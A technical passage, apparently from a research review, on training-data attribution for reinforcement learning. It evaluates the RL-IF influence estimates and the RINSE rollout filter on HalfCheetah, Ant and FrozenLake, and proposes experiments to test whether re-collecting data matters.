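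In practice, the researchers replace $P$ with the policy's probability of the recorded action. The term then accounts for different actions in the states the agent visited, but not for the different states those actions would have led to. This is a large omission for the cheetah on its back, because without the early kick it might never have reached the states in which it gets up and runs.

The estimates were tested over two consecutive rounds of PPO. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, the agent was retrained 32 times without the subset, gathering new data for the later round, and the change in the return target was averaged over the 32 runs. The LDS figures are averages over three seeds.

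| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| *RL-IF* with both terms | 0.218 | 0.192 |
| *RL-IF* without the sampling term | 0.218 | 0.191 |
| TracIn | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| random scores | −0.063 | −0.031 |

*RL-IF* does better than TracIn, but the correlations are weak. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, a score of 0.22 means that the estimate ranks two subsets in the correct order of effect about 57% of the time, compared with 55% for TracIn and 50% for guessing. *MAGIC* had an LDS of 0.96 on its image classifier, but in a much easier setting with fixed data and a fixed training order.

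Noise in the measured effects may explain part of the difference. Even a perfect estimate would score below 1 if 32 retrainings were too few to measure the true effects precisely. Splitting the 32 runs into two halves and correlating the results would show the highest score possible. Two rounds are also a tiny part of training, which took 500 rounds in the paper's other HalfCheetah tests.

The estimates are still useful for filtering. The paper's filter, *RINSE*, trains normally for up to five rounds, then scores all the records from those rounds using estimates that leave out the sampling term. It deletes some of the records with the most negative scores, usually up to 10% of the data. It then goes back to the start of those rounds and trains again on the remaining records. Across six environments, RINSE needed on average 56% as much data as standard PPO to reach the same performance, while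 IIF needed 68%. RINSE roughly doubles the computation per round, so it saved little or no time on Ant and took longer than standard PPO on FrozenLake.

The best HalfCheetah agents reached a return of about 1,470, far below the expert reference of 12,135 given earlier, so these results concern an early stage of learning. *RINSE* also retrains on recorded data within each window, which is replay, so its success can't show that collecting the data again makes no difference.

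### Whether recollection matters in practice

Rege proves that re-collecting data can reverse an attribution, but in the HalfCheetah and Ant tests, accounting for new data improved the estimates by at most 0.001. These findings are compatible because the reversal needs very large steps, and the two robots were trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. Rege's result for small steps suggests that the difference over two rounds would be small.

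Unlike the earlier tests, a third test in *RL-IF* favored the sampling term. It used FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times as high. The researchers removed single records, let the agent gather new data and compared the measured effects with the estimates. The correlation was 0.69 with the sampling term, 0.46 without it and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage could be due to chance, but the theory predicts it.

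To tell when the sampling term matters, the researchers propose multiplying the learning rate by a measure of how sensitive the data are to the policy, then dividing by the curvature of the loss. The result for FrozenLake is about 500 times as large as for HalfCheetah and about 18,000 times as large as for Ant. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only three environments doesn't establish it as a rule.

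A theorem in *RL-IF* bounds the relative size of the sampling term, and the bound grows only slowly with the number of rounds. But the theorem assumes that the learning rate in each round is the initial rate divided by the round number. With the constant rates common in practice, the same argument gives a bound that can grow exponentially.

The equal scores on HalfCheetah and Ant show only that adding one approximate term hardly changes an estimate that was already poor. The term could miss a large effect from re-collecting data, especially since it ignores changes in the states that the agent visits.

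Measuring the effect directly would settle this. For each subset, a researcher could retrain on the recorded second-round data and again on newly gathered data, and compare the effects. At the paper's speed of 18 seconds per HalfCheetah round, 32 retrainings for each of 100 subsets would take about 32 hours with new data, and about as long with the recorded data. Repeating this over 5, 20 and 50 rounds, and with several learning rates, would show when the two effects differ.

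The choice of what to remove also matters. A random subset seldom contains every record of a rare discovery, so removing it will rarely change what the agent goes on to explore. A better test would remove the first few successes in a task such as MiniGrid, where the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal. Collecting the data again after that removal would probably make a difference, at least in some training runs.

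Hu and colleagues also used their filter to make a language model less toxic with less training, as did *RL-IF* with its own. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) also filters a language model's own outputs during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model. It found that ranking training steps only by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs.

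The same kind of test would work for a robot. A researcher could train a cheetah robot online, give it a bonus for lifting its front leg during round 10 only, continue training for another 40 rounds, and check whether a method traces any remaining leg-lifting to round 10. The researcher could then remove the bonus and rerun the later rounds twice, once with the old data and once with new data. Comparing the results would show how much of the habit came from the bonus and how much from the experience the agent gathered because of it.
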